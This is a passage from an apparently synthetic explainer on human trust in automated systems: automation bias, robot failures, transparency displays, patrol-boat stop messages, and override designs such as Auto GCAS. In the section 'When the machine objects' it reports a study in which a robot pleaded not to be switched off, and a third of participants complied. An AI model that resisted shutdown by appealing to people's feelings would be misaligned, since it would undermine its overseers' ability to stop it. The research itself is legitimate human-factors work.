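These ratings make sense as moral judgements, but they are a poor way to predict whether the partner will find the next explosive. A partner with a weak sensor will probably miss that one too, whereas a partner that took a risk to save time might take a safer route if told to. Yet the students rated the partner's ability higher after learning that its sensor had failed. Some blamed the sensor instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The patrol boat's operator would make the same mistake by forgiving a missed net because "it was only the sonar".

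Kox and colleagues included an explanation in every mission, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. They had also told the students to stay close to the partner, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have stopped following it. The students' answers about whether they would take the partner on another mission did not differ reliably between the two explanations.

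### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, observed what people did after they had seen a robot fail. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 42 volunteers to a conference room. In some cases it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and in others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

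In *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner et al. (2018) report that all 13 volunteers whose robot had worked properly followed it. Of the 29 who had seen it fail, 27 followed it or stood by it. Most of them said they had noticed its earlier mistake. Some volunteers followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers had expected the opposite because people in their online experiments had behaved differently. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people chose whether to use a robot guide in a virtual maze, saw how well it did, and chose again before a second maze. When the robot guided them badly, their self-reported trust dropped by 53%, and these ratings mostly matched their decisions to use the robot.

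The stakes seem to have affected how many people kept following the robot after it failed, but higher stakes didn't always mean a larger drop. When players could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for a quick exit, one failure reduced the number who followed the robot by 30%. Some who no longer trusted it kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none. When the instructions said that players' characters would survive only if they got out in time, the number who followed fell by 50%. In the real hallway full of smoke, it hardly fell.

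The smoke raised the stakes, but it did not seem to make the volunteers more careful. Wagner et al. suggest that the volunteers may have considered the robot's poor navigation irrelevant to its emergency guidance, or may not have felt in danger. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. Emergencies can also make people passive and willing to accept directions. Many of the volunteers had looked almost entirely at the robot and hadn't noticed the exit sign.

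This last explanation seems the most useful for understanding operators. The maze players had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, so they knew they had a choice. When the researchers first tried the office scenario on a screen, they also asked people whether they wanted the robot to lead them out. Many more declined after seeing it get lost on the way to a meeting. In the real building, nobody asked the volunteers whether they wanted help, and they just saw a lit-up robot pointing the way.

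Someone evacuating a building can't take control of the robot, as Robinette and colleagues point out, whereas an operator usually can. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, users could interrupt a robot's autonomous operation. Drops in the robot's reliability affected how often they switched modes, and early drops sharply lowered their trust. On a quiet day, the patrol boat's operator is probably more like a maze player, with several options on the screen and time to remember past mistakes. When several alarms are sounding, the operator may notice only the course the boat proposes.

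When researchers asked the volunteers after the fire whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. They may have inferred their trust from what they had just done, so these ratings need careful reading. People can also comply with a machine they suspect. Wagner et al. describe an experiment in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

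### When the machine objects

An operator may decide to override a system and then hesitate because it objects. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018) describes a test of this with a small humanoid robot. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with it, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they wanted to. In about half the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

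Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. People who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds after a plea and less than five without one. They took longest, about 14 seconds, when a businesslike robot objected, and about six seconds when a chatty one did. A plea may be more surprising from a machine that has shown no sign of feelings.

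Some people left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or wanted to respect its wishes. Others did so because they were surprised, curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong. Leaving it on would do no harm, and people disagreed about whether the announcement asked them to turn it off or left the choice to them. An operator trying to stop a runaway boat would have a much stronger reason to act.

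The robot's plea stopped almost a third of people from switching it off, even though it contained no information about a hazard and so gave them no reason to think that switching it off was a mistake. A delay of a few seconds can also matter in a physical system. Qantas flight 72, for example, lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

### Looking away, or looking and still deferring

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the term weak automation bias for following a faulty machine without checking other evidence, and strong automation bias for checking the evidence but believing the machine anyway. Suppose the patrol boat turns for home and reports that it is low on fuel, while a separate gauge on the operator's console shows half a tank. An operator who accepts the report without looking at the gauge shows weak bias, while one who reads the gauge but still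 assumes the boat is right shows strong bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots followed it, although other instruments contradicted it. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The percentages don't show whether the pilots who complied had looked at the other instruments, so we can't tell from them which kind of bias was responsible.

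Reminding operators to check the gauge may reduce weak bias, but operators with strong bias have already checked it and need a reason to trust it over the boat. Bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with analysis. A deviation may bias operators even more, because the system has already acted.

Strong bias is harder to identify than its definition suggests. An operator on a routine patrol who accepts the boat's stop even though the camera shows clear water is following the machine despite contrary evidence. This is still the right decision, because the threshold for deferring on such a patrol is low.

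The definition of automation bias also affects who gets the blame. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contradictory evidence was available, and they would exclude some errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They still include the Patriot shootdowns because the operators had seen that some displays were wrong, although this gave the operators only a general reason for doubt.

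### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They usually then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

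People with the least background in AI changed their answers after an algorithm's recommendation about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge better how much to trust it. People also switched more often on difficult rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. They followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred an algorithm in training to a human in training.

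The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer does not always show automation bias. The measure includes changes from wrong to right, and it covers rounds in which the adviser had agreed with the participant from the start. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. There were also few real experts, as only 25 people got full marks on both questions about AI.

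In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken recommendation, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). They were also more likely to look at the tool's own indicators of confidence. About twice as many cadets as civilians worried about dangerous consequences of AI, but 87.7% of cadets saw strong benefits in it, compared with 72.5% of the public.

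West Point teaches every cadet about AI, so the result may show that training works. But Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed the public by June 2023, and the cadets took part in May 2025. Many people started using chatbots in between, and some of the cadets' advantage may come from that experience. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

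### Giving up on a machine that is usually right

People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms them. Trust may fall further when the machine is likeable. In an experiment described in George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, the more engaging robot had more trust to lose.

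In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

False alarms can wear down trust even without a major failure. The Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay inside when a fire alarm sounds, and the patrol boat's operator could pick up the same habit. At the error rates used earlier, the boat's first five stops would all be false alarms for about one operator in five. It would be natural for that operator to start overriding the boat without much thought, which would be a mistake on a routine patrol.

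If the boat hits a net that it failed to detect, the operator has a reason to worry when the boat reports nothing, but only a weak reason to ignore it when it stops. Even if it detected 80% of obstacles instead of 95%, the probability that a given stop was warranted would fall only from 28% to 25%. Researchers are still studying how people respond to different kinds of error. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), for instance, uses simulated drones.

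The effect of one mistake also seems to depend on a person's earlier experience with the system. After an automation surprise, 59% of the Dutch pilots in de Boer and Dekker's study said their trust had not changed, but one bad trip through a maze cut people's trust in a robot by about half. The pilots had long experience of automation, whereas the maze players had seen the robot work only once, so its failure was much of what they knew about it. An operator on a first mission with a new boat may react more like a maze player.

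### Experience, stakes and blame

The findings conflict most sharply when the decision is about killing someone. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation with uncertain images. About two-thirds changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024). The researchers had told them the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random, so following it could not make anyone more accurate.

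Israeli military personnel reacted in the opposite way in the study "Black Box Warfare" (abstract in Schneier, 2026, in *AI for Military Support*). The researchers built a replica of a real targeting-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 people. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

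Military experience could account for some of this difference, since soldiers may know more about how targeting goes wrong. But experience doesn't always protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. They also cite research in which mistaken computer advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. Kahn and colleagues review research in which people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

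Experience can therefore make people more or less likely to check a system. The cadets had studied how AI fails, which gives a person reasons to check it. Someone who has watched one system work properly for years has learned that checking it is usually a waste of time. A veteran operator may have both kinds of experience, and hours at the console do not indicate which will matter more when the boat deviates.

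People's accounts of their trust in a machine may not predict how they act. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify* (2024), US service members' trust in AI partners depends on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. But nearly all the volunteers in the smoke-filled building stayed with the robot, even though they had no specifications to consult and had good evidence that it was ineffective.

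Fear of blame may explain some of the remaining conflict. Kahn and colleagues point out that people tend to judge a harmful failure to act less severely than a harmful action. An officer who rejects an algorithm's recommendation to strike has killed nobody, even if the target later attacks. An operator who leaves the patrol boat stopped in the channel may also feel less responsible for what happens than one who orders it forward into a net. If so, operators will be too willing to accept a machine's decision to stop and too reluctant to accept its decision to act.

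This explanation does not fit Holbrook and colleagues' participants well, since they changed their minds about whom to kill on a robot's advice. Nobody would have held them or the Israeli personnel responsible for a death in a simulation, but the Israelis may have acted out of the habit of answering for real strikes.

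## What should the system tell the operator when it departs from the plan?

An operator learns very little from a speed of zero and a message about an obstacle, because many different causes can produce them. *Transparency* is how far a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. More transparency usually helps, but some additions to a display have led people to make worse decisions, and an operator may have only a few seconds to read the display.

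### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, worked out what such a display should contain. Most of them were at the US Army Research Laboratory. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the parts of a situation, understand what the parts mean together, and then predict what will happen. Their model has three matching levels of information:

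1. What the system is doing: its current state, its goal and its proposed action. The patrol boat has stopped and still intends to pass through the channel.
2. Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The sonar has a contact ahead, and a rule forbids approaching contacts in narrow water.
3. What it expects, and how sure it is. The contact may be a net, and the boat will back out if nobody intervenes.

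Endsley's levels build on each other, but an operator can use the third without the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that telling the operator the action and the expected outcome may be enough when time is short. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the experiments to that date and noted that nobody had tested this shortcut.

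The model is meant to produce calibrated trust, so a good display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable boat. Chen and colleagues also list the mistake of rightly rejecting the machine's plan but replacing it with another bad one.

### Do reasons improve decisions?

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software planner recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

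In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. The figures in the first two columns come from Bhaskara's account, and the last column is their average, weighted by the five right and three wrong recommendations.

| Display | Accepted a right recommendation | Rejected a wrong one | Correct overall |
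|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasons helped people with both good and bad recommendations. Showing the uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good recommendations, but it made them much better at rejecting bad ones. They still accepted almost one in five bad recommendations. Neither response time nor workload increased.

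The patrol boat's operator has a harder job than the participants in Mercado and colleagues' study, who chose between two plans before any vehicle moved. The supporting information on their screens was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. But if the boat's system misidentifies an echo as a net, the reason it gives the operator will be false.

Other experiments had more mixed results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a near-repeat by Stowers and colleagues, in which people again did best with the fullest display but took longer to respond. Helldin and colleagues found that extra information about a target classifier improved decisions but slowed responses and added work.

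In another experiment, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. Adding a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made people less complacent when they knew little about the new route. When the software also gave the age of the fog report, such as "1 hour", people went back to accepting bad recommendations and reported more trust in the software.

Fog can clear in an hour, so the age of a fog report matters. But participants had to work out what the number implied while they watched for threats and answered messages. A longer message, such as "Fog report is an hour old and may be out of date", would probably have been more useful. When participants had information about both routes, the reasons helped little, and participants prone to complacency did worse when given reasons.

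### Evidence that can contradict the machine

A reason is most useful if it helps the operator notice when the machine is wrong. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated a robot that scouted buildings for a human teammate. The robot called each building safe or dangerous, and the teammate decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again.

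Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. The researchers also varied what the robot added to its verdict. The results for the faulty robot were as follows.

| What the robot added | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Trust in its ability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 72% | 4.3 |
| Chemical sensor and camera readings | 43% | 74% | 4.3 |
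| The same, plus what its microphone heard | 94% | 87% | 6.1 |
| How confident it was | 97% | 92% | 6.2 |

Two sensor readings gave no significant improvement over none. If the camera detected nobody, the participant still did not know whether anyone was there. The microphone could pick up hostile voices in a room that looked empty, so it let people catch the camera's mistakes. The confidence figure helped in a similar way, by falling when the robot's sensor readings conflicted.

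Wang and colleagues added the microphone and confidence versions in a second round of the study and also removed a sentence advising people to wear the gear, so the comparison is imperfect. But the difference is so large that removing this sentence is unlikely to explain much of it.

The patrol boat would need a second kind of sensor to gain as much, because a confidence figure based on its sonar alone could stay high while the sonar was wrong. Operators can also overestimate how much a confidence figure explains. Participants who saw only the percentage felt that they understood the robot's decisions, although they could not have known that the camera needed repair.

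None of the explanations made a significant difference with the robot that was always right. Operators may therefore see little value in a good display during a month of faultless patrols, but need it badly on the night when the system makes a mistake.

### Explaining a surprise

In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons, Hamdan and Vo studied a case closer to a deviation. They showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned path on one search and left it on a later one. The robot and its human partner debriefed after each search, and the researchers compared four kinds of explanation for the change of path.

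Trust fell after the deviation, as did ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. People also assigned more of the responsibility to the robot and less to its partner. Explanations limited the damage best when they gave the robot's reason for leaving the path and mentioned something it had noticed around it. An apology would have fitted badly, because an unexpected action need not be a mistake. It is therefore better for the patrol boat to start with what it has detected, such as "Sonar contact ahead", than with an apology for the delay.

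The participants watched someone else's robot and rated it afterwards, so the experiment shows which explanations preserve trust, not which ones help an operator decide. Trust should fall after an unwarranted deviation, even if the robot reports a weak sensor as the cause, as the partner in the explosives simulation did.

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could name the cause of a robot's failure. Each of 186 people watched three videos of a robot assembling gearbox kits while an experimenter interfered, for example by moving a bin of screws. One version of the robot said only that it could not complete its task. Another named the step that had failed, for example "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".

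The most informative version used *assumption checkers*, small monitors that check the conditions an action depends on, such as whether the screw tray is within reach. When a check failed, the robot reported which assumption was false and which step it would be unable to do, before attempting that step.

| What the robot reported | Named the cause: bin empty | Bin moved | Tray too far away | Trust (out of 7) |
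|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it had failed | 24% | 59% | 33% | 3.7 |
| The step that failed | 38% | 57% | 39% | 4.1 |
| The assumption that failed | 63% | 73% | 81% | 4.5 |

Most people (127) preferred the early report, while 49 chose the failed-step report and 7 chose the bare announcement. People also thought the early report's timing was better. But it was both earlier and more informative, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the timing contributed to the preference. People also rated the timing of the failed-step report above that of the bare announcement, though both came at the same moment, which suggests that people see a message as more prompt when it is more useful.

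People who were told only that the robot had failed still rated their confidence in their diagnosis at 5.2 out of 7. An operator who gets no explanation may not feel uninformed, and may settle on a cause and act on it.

A system that refuses a command can also suggest an alternative. In *Beyond Justification*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) propose that a robot may seem more trustworthy if it offers something constructive along with its reason for refusing. *When Robots Say No*, a benchmark paper with the same main title as the firefighting study, had people rate written scenarios in which a robot received an unsafe order. Trust averaged 2.8 out of 7 when the robot obeyed, 6.1 when it refused out of concern for people, and 6.2 when it refused and proposed something safer. People judged the refusal with a proposal the safest, but adding the proposal barely raised their trust.

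An alternative is more practically useful to the patrol boat's operator. On the urgent delivery, deferring to the boat would have had serious consequences, but a side channel reduced them to a few minutes' delay. If the boat has already worked out such a route but doesn't show it on the screen, the operator could override a refusal because they see no better option.

An autonomous boat that refuses an order for two reasons should report both. If it reports only a hot engine, the operator will wait for the engine to cool and repeat the order, only to find that a safety rule also forbids it.

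### Showing intent through movement

An operator can learn something from how a boat moves before any text arrives. In 2013 Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished *predictable* motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly. The most efficient route is often predictable but not very legible.

Suppose the channel splits 100 metres ahead of the patrol boat. One exit is 30 metres to the left of its present line and the other is 30 metres to the right. The boat intends to go left. An observer who assumes that boats avoid needless detours can compare how far out of its way the boat would have gone for each exit:

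1. Add the distance travelled so far to the shortest remaining distance to the left exit.
2. Subtract the shortest distance from the start to that exit. The result, $d_L$, is the detour if the boat is going left.
3. Do the same for the right exit to get $d_R$.
4. Treat the smaller detour as the likelier explanation.

If both exits seemed equally likely at the start, and each 10 metres of detour makes an exit less likely by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), then

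$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{-d_L/10}}{e^{-d_L/10}+e^{-d_R/10}}.$$

| Boat's position after 50 metres of forward progress | $d_L$ | $d_R$ | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the middle | 3.9 m | 3.9 m | 50% |
| On the direct line to the left exit | 0 m | 15.1 m | 82% |
| Already 30 metres to the left | 3.9 m | 32.0 m | 94% |

Turning early and turning late both add 3.9 metres to the trip. With an early turn, the operator can be almost sure by the halfway point where the system is heading, but with a late turn they still have to guess.

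The method assumes that the operator is watching and has thought of both exits. It also works better for deviations than for refusals, since a motionless boat gives the operator no path to interpret. Backing away from the suspected net would at least show that the engine works and that the problem is in front of the boat.

### Sending only the missing fact

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues point out in *The Journey or the Destination* (2024) that robots increasingly receive goals instead of detailed instructions, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. A route can look wrong only because the operator lacks a fact that the machine has. *Model reconciliation*, which Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the machine's plan look right to the operator.

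For example, an operator might expect a boat to take 10 minutes through the main channel and 14 through the side channel. The boat turns into the side channel, which looks like a mistake. But its information about the main channel differs from the operator's in three ways: a current adds 2 minutes, a new speed limit adds 1, and a net would force the boat to turn back, adding 20.

The software keeps an estimate of what the operator believes and tests the effect of adding facts to it. If it adds the current, the main channel takes 12 minutes and still looks better than the side channel. If it adds the speed limit instead, the main channel takes 11 minutes, and with both facts it takes 13. Adding the net alone raises the time to 30 minutes, which makes the side channel the obvious choice. The boat therefore reports only "Net across main channel". The other two facts are true, but the operator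 doesn't need them to understand the turn.

This keeps messages short, but it depends on a good guess about what the operator already knows. It also assumes that the machine's information is correct. If the operator knows that a fishing crew lifted the net at noon and the boat doesn't, the boat's information is out of date. The expanded transparency model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* therefore has information flowing both ways. In one of its examples, a machine lists the constraints behind a plan, and the person, who knows more about the mission, tells it to ignore one of them. The patrol boat's operator needs a similar way to enter "net removed", or the boat will keep avoiding the net's old position all afternoon.

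### Before, during and after

The best time to explain a boat's rules is before the mission. Bhaskara describes Joseph Lyons's 2013 model, under which an operator should know in advance when and why a robot may override a human directive. An operator who has learned that the boat halts at every contact in survey mode can understand why it stopped from one word on the screen.

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested an explanation given in advance. Sixty people played a video game while monitoring a small robot crossing a map, and they pressed a button if it entered certain squares. The researchers told half of them that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. In the first two of three trials, this group paid more attention to the game than the others did. By the third trial the others had caught up, presumably because they had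 seen how the robot behaved. Questionnaires about trust did not detect the difference.

An operator with several boats would welcome that freedom to look elsewhere. But the robot entered the forbidden squares in two of the three trials, so the briefing made people more relaxed about a robot that would break its rule. A briefing should also cover what the boat does when it fails.

If the boat can predict a problem, it should tell the operator before it departs from the plan. If a boat moving at 4 metres a second reports "Contact 200 m ahead, will stop at 40 m", the operator has about 40 seconds to look at the sonar picture before the boat stops, rather than finding out only when it does.

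Once the boat has stopped, the first message has to be very short. People read roughly four words a second, so an operator doing nothing else can read about 20 words in five seconds. That is enough to state the action, its apparent cause and what will happen next. The apparent cause is worth including because two or three words may be enough to distinguish a possible net from a lost radio link, and the suggestion that operators in a hurry can do without reasons is untested. Sensor images, error rates and alternative routes can follow when the operator asks or has a moment to look.

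The system can provide the full record afterwards. It should include the raw sonar data, the mode history and whatever the operator saw at the time, so that someone can find out whether the stop was warranted. A detailed account of the software's reasoning is also useful at that point, but it would distract an operator whose boat is drifting towards a bank.

### Two versions of the patrol boat's message

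A poor message might read:

> WARNING. Obstacle detected. Unable to continue safely. Confidence 95%. Operator action required.

It sounds urgent and precise, but the operator cannot tell where the obstacle is, which sensor found it, what the boat is doing now or how long there is to decide. A better one would begin with 18 words:

> STOPPED. Possible net 40 m ahead. Sonar only. Holding here; backing out at 14:35 unless you choose otherwise.

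The rest would appear underneath:

> There is a 28% chance that the obstacle is real. The camera view is clear but does not show anything below the surface, and nothing is marked on the chart. The system is in transit mode, and the engine and radio link are normal. You can view the sonar image (10 seconds), take the side channel (adds 6 minutes), continue, take manual control, or abort.

The message starts with "Stopped" because the operator needs to know what the boat did before the reasons can make sense. The lines about the engine, the link and the mode rule out some other causes of the stop. Every such message should include the mode, for the same reason that the drone-boat programme added a prominent mode display after the harbour accident.

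The words "sonar only" are meant to keep the operator from counting several alarms as separate detections. The note about the camera is just as important, because clear water on the screen looks like evidence against a net but is hardly evidence at all. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study did well when they could compare one sensor with another, but here the operator can see from the message why comparing the sonar with the camera won't help.

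The 95% in the poor version is the share of real obstacles that the sonar detects. The operator needs to know how likely it is that this stop is warranted, which is 28% at the error rates used earlier. An operator who confuses the two could think a doubtful stop is almost certainly warranted. A percentage is a reasonable format. Wang and colleagues cite a medical study in which people made better decisions with "67%" than with "2 out of 3", although the participants said they preferred words. The uncertainty around the 28% can stay on a separate page, since an ambiguous extra number harmed the convoy drivers' decisions.

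The line about backing out at 14:35 gives both the boat's next action and the deadline. Without it, an operator may assume that the boat will stay where it is if they say nothing. The line also shows how much time there is for a check. If the boat will hold for three more minutes, the operator clearly has time for a 10-second look at the sonar image.

Listing the options helps keep the operator from rejecting the boat's choice and then picking something worse. Showing that the side channel adds six minutes lets the operator weigh that option immediately. The list includes "Continue" because the boat is more likely to be wrong than right, and continuing may be the best choice on an urgent delivery.

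### Can an explanation do harm?

An explanation, good or bad, can persuade people even when the machine is wrong. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) modelled how people's trust changed after a robot failed to deliver medicine. People were more likely to keep high trust in the robot when it denied responsibility than when it explained the failure or apologised, probably because they blamed something other than the robot. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68% of participants who worked with an attentive but poorly performing robot reported high trust in it. One of them said that a robot that could sense her must be reliable. Neither a denial nor an attentive manner indicates whether the robot will get the next task right.

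An explanation can raise operators' trust without misleading them. When the faulty robot stated its confidence, Wang and colleagues' participants trusted it almost as much as the perfect one, and they made far better decisions because they knew when to ignore it. Mercado and colleagues' participants rejected more bad advice as the display showed more information. In the convoy experiment, however, trust and bad decisions increased together. Tests of a new display for the patrol boat should therefore measure both how much operators trust the boat and how often they reject unwarranted stops.

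Deception by an enemy is harder to deal with, because a boat using a false satellite position will report its reasons just as clearly. The control station can help by displaying independent data, such as a radar track from shore, next to the boat's report.

The evidence on workload is mixed but fairly reassuring. Chen and colleagues expected more information to mean more work, but Bhaskara found no increase in reported workload in any of the three studies that had measured it. The drawbacks that did appear were mostly slower responses, as in Stowers and colleagues' experiment. However, these were orderly laboratory tasks. The crew of Qantas flight 72 had more messages than they could read, and might have missed even a clear explanation of the dive. If ten patrol boats stop together, ten well-written messages could be nearly as bad, so one message about all ten would be better.

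Explaining a departure over the radio can also help an enemy. Encryption hides the words, but a transmission can still reveal where the boat is, and a burst of traffic just after it stops suggests that something has gone wrong. If the boat shows its intent through legible movement, anyone on the bank can also see which exit it is heading for. None of the experiments included an eavesdropper, so they did not measure how much secrecy is lost by explaining or how much worse operators do without an explanation.

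The boat can send a much shorter radio message if it and the control station share a list of standard phrases before the mission. The action, cause, confidence level and next step would each take four bits, enough for 16 options, and the distance and deadline would each take eight. The whole message would be 32 bits before encryption, and the station's software can turn it back into full sentences. A 50-kilobyte sonar image is 12,500 times as large, so on a watched coast the operator may have to decide without seeing it.

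## How should the override be built, and who gets the last word in the moment?

The patrol boat's designers have to decide before it leaves harbour whether it will move if it reports a net and the operator still wants to go on, because nobody can negotiate the rule during the mission. Aircraft designers have faced the same choice for decades. Some have given the last word to the machine, some have given it to the pilot, and others let the pilot overrule the machine, but only with effort.

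### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a US fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. Pilots can pass out in hard turns, and busy pilots can become disoriented or focus on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them.

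The software uses precise navigation and data on the aircraft's performance, according to MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically*. It also uses a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. As long as that path clears the ground by a small margin, the system does nothing. When the margin runs out, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

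Suppose a jet is diving at 200 metres a second, 30 degrees below the horizon, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull bends its path into a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres. Levelling off therefore uses up roughly

$$1000 \times (1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 134 \text{ metres}.$$

Over flat ground, the system can wait until the jet is a little above that height, less than two seconds from impact, with some allowance for rolling upright. If it acted five seconds earlier, at about 630 metres, it would interrupt every pilot who planned to pull out at 500 metres.

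This is why the system waits so long. Its design rules are, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would probably switch off a device that kept interrupting their manoeuvres, and then it would save nobody. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, specifies that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting also makes a mistaken override less likely, because a pilot may be diving deliberately at 630 metres but almost never at the last point where recovery is possible.

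Defence Blog notes that Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot but has an override function. In the F-16, this is a switch on the control stick. If the pilot does nothing, the system still acts, which is essential because the pilot may be unconscious and unable to give permission. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, described such a case, the fourth confirmed save.

Lockheed Martin now credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory, counting from September 2014, puts the totals at 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Both counts cover only saves and leave out needless pull-ups, so they can't show how well the system follows its first two rules.

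Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed US Air Force F-16 pilots during the system's first year in the field. They reported in 2017 that most pilots accepted and trusted it, helped by news of the lives it had saved. Many kept a healthy scepticism, and they tended to blame faults on hardware instead of the system. The researchers also found that a display cue showing how close the system was to activating could change how pilots flew. A pilot who can see the limit coming may start using it as a guide, which the designers did not intend.

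More pilots will soon fly with Auto GCAS. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel's F-16s will get it too, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Überlingen and the rule for airliners

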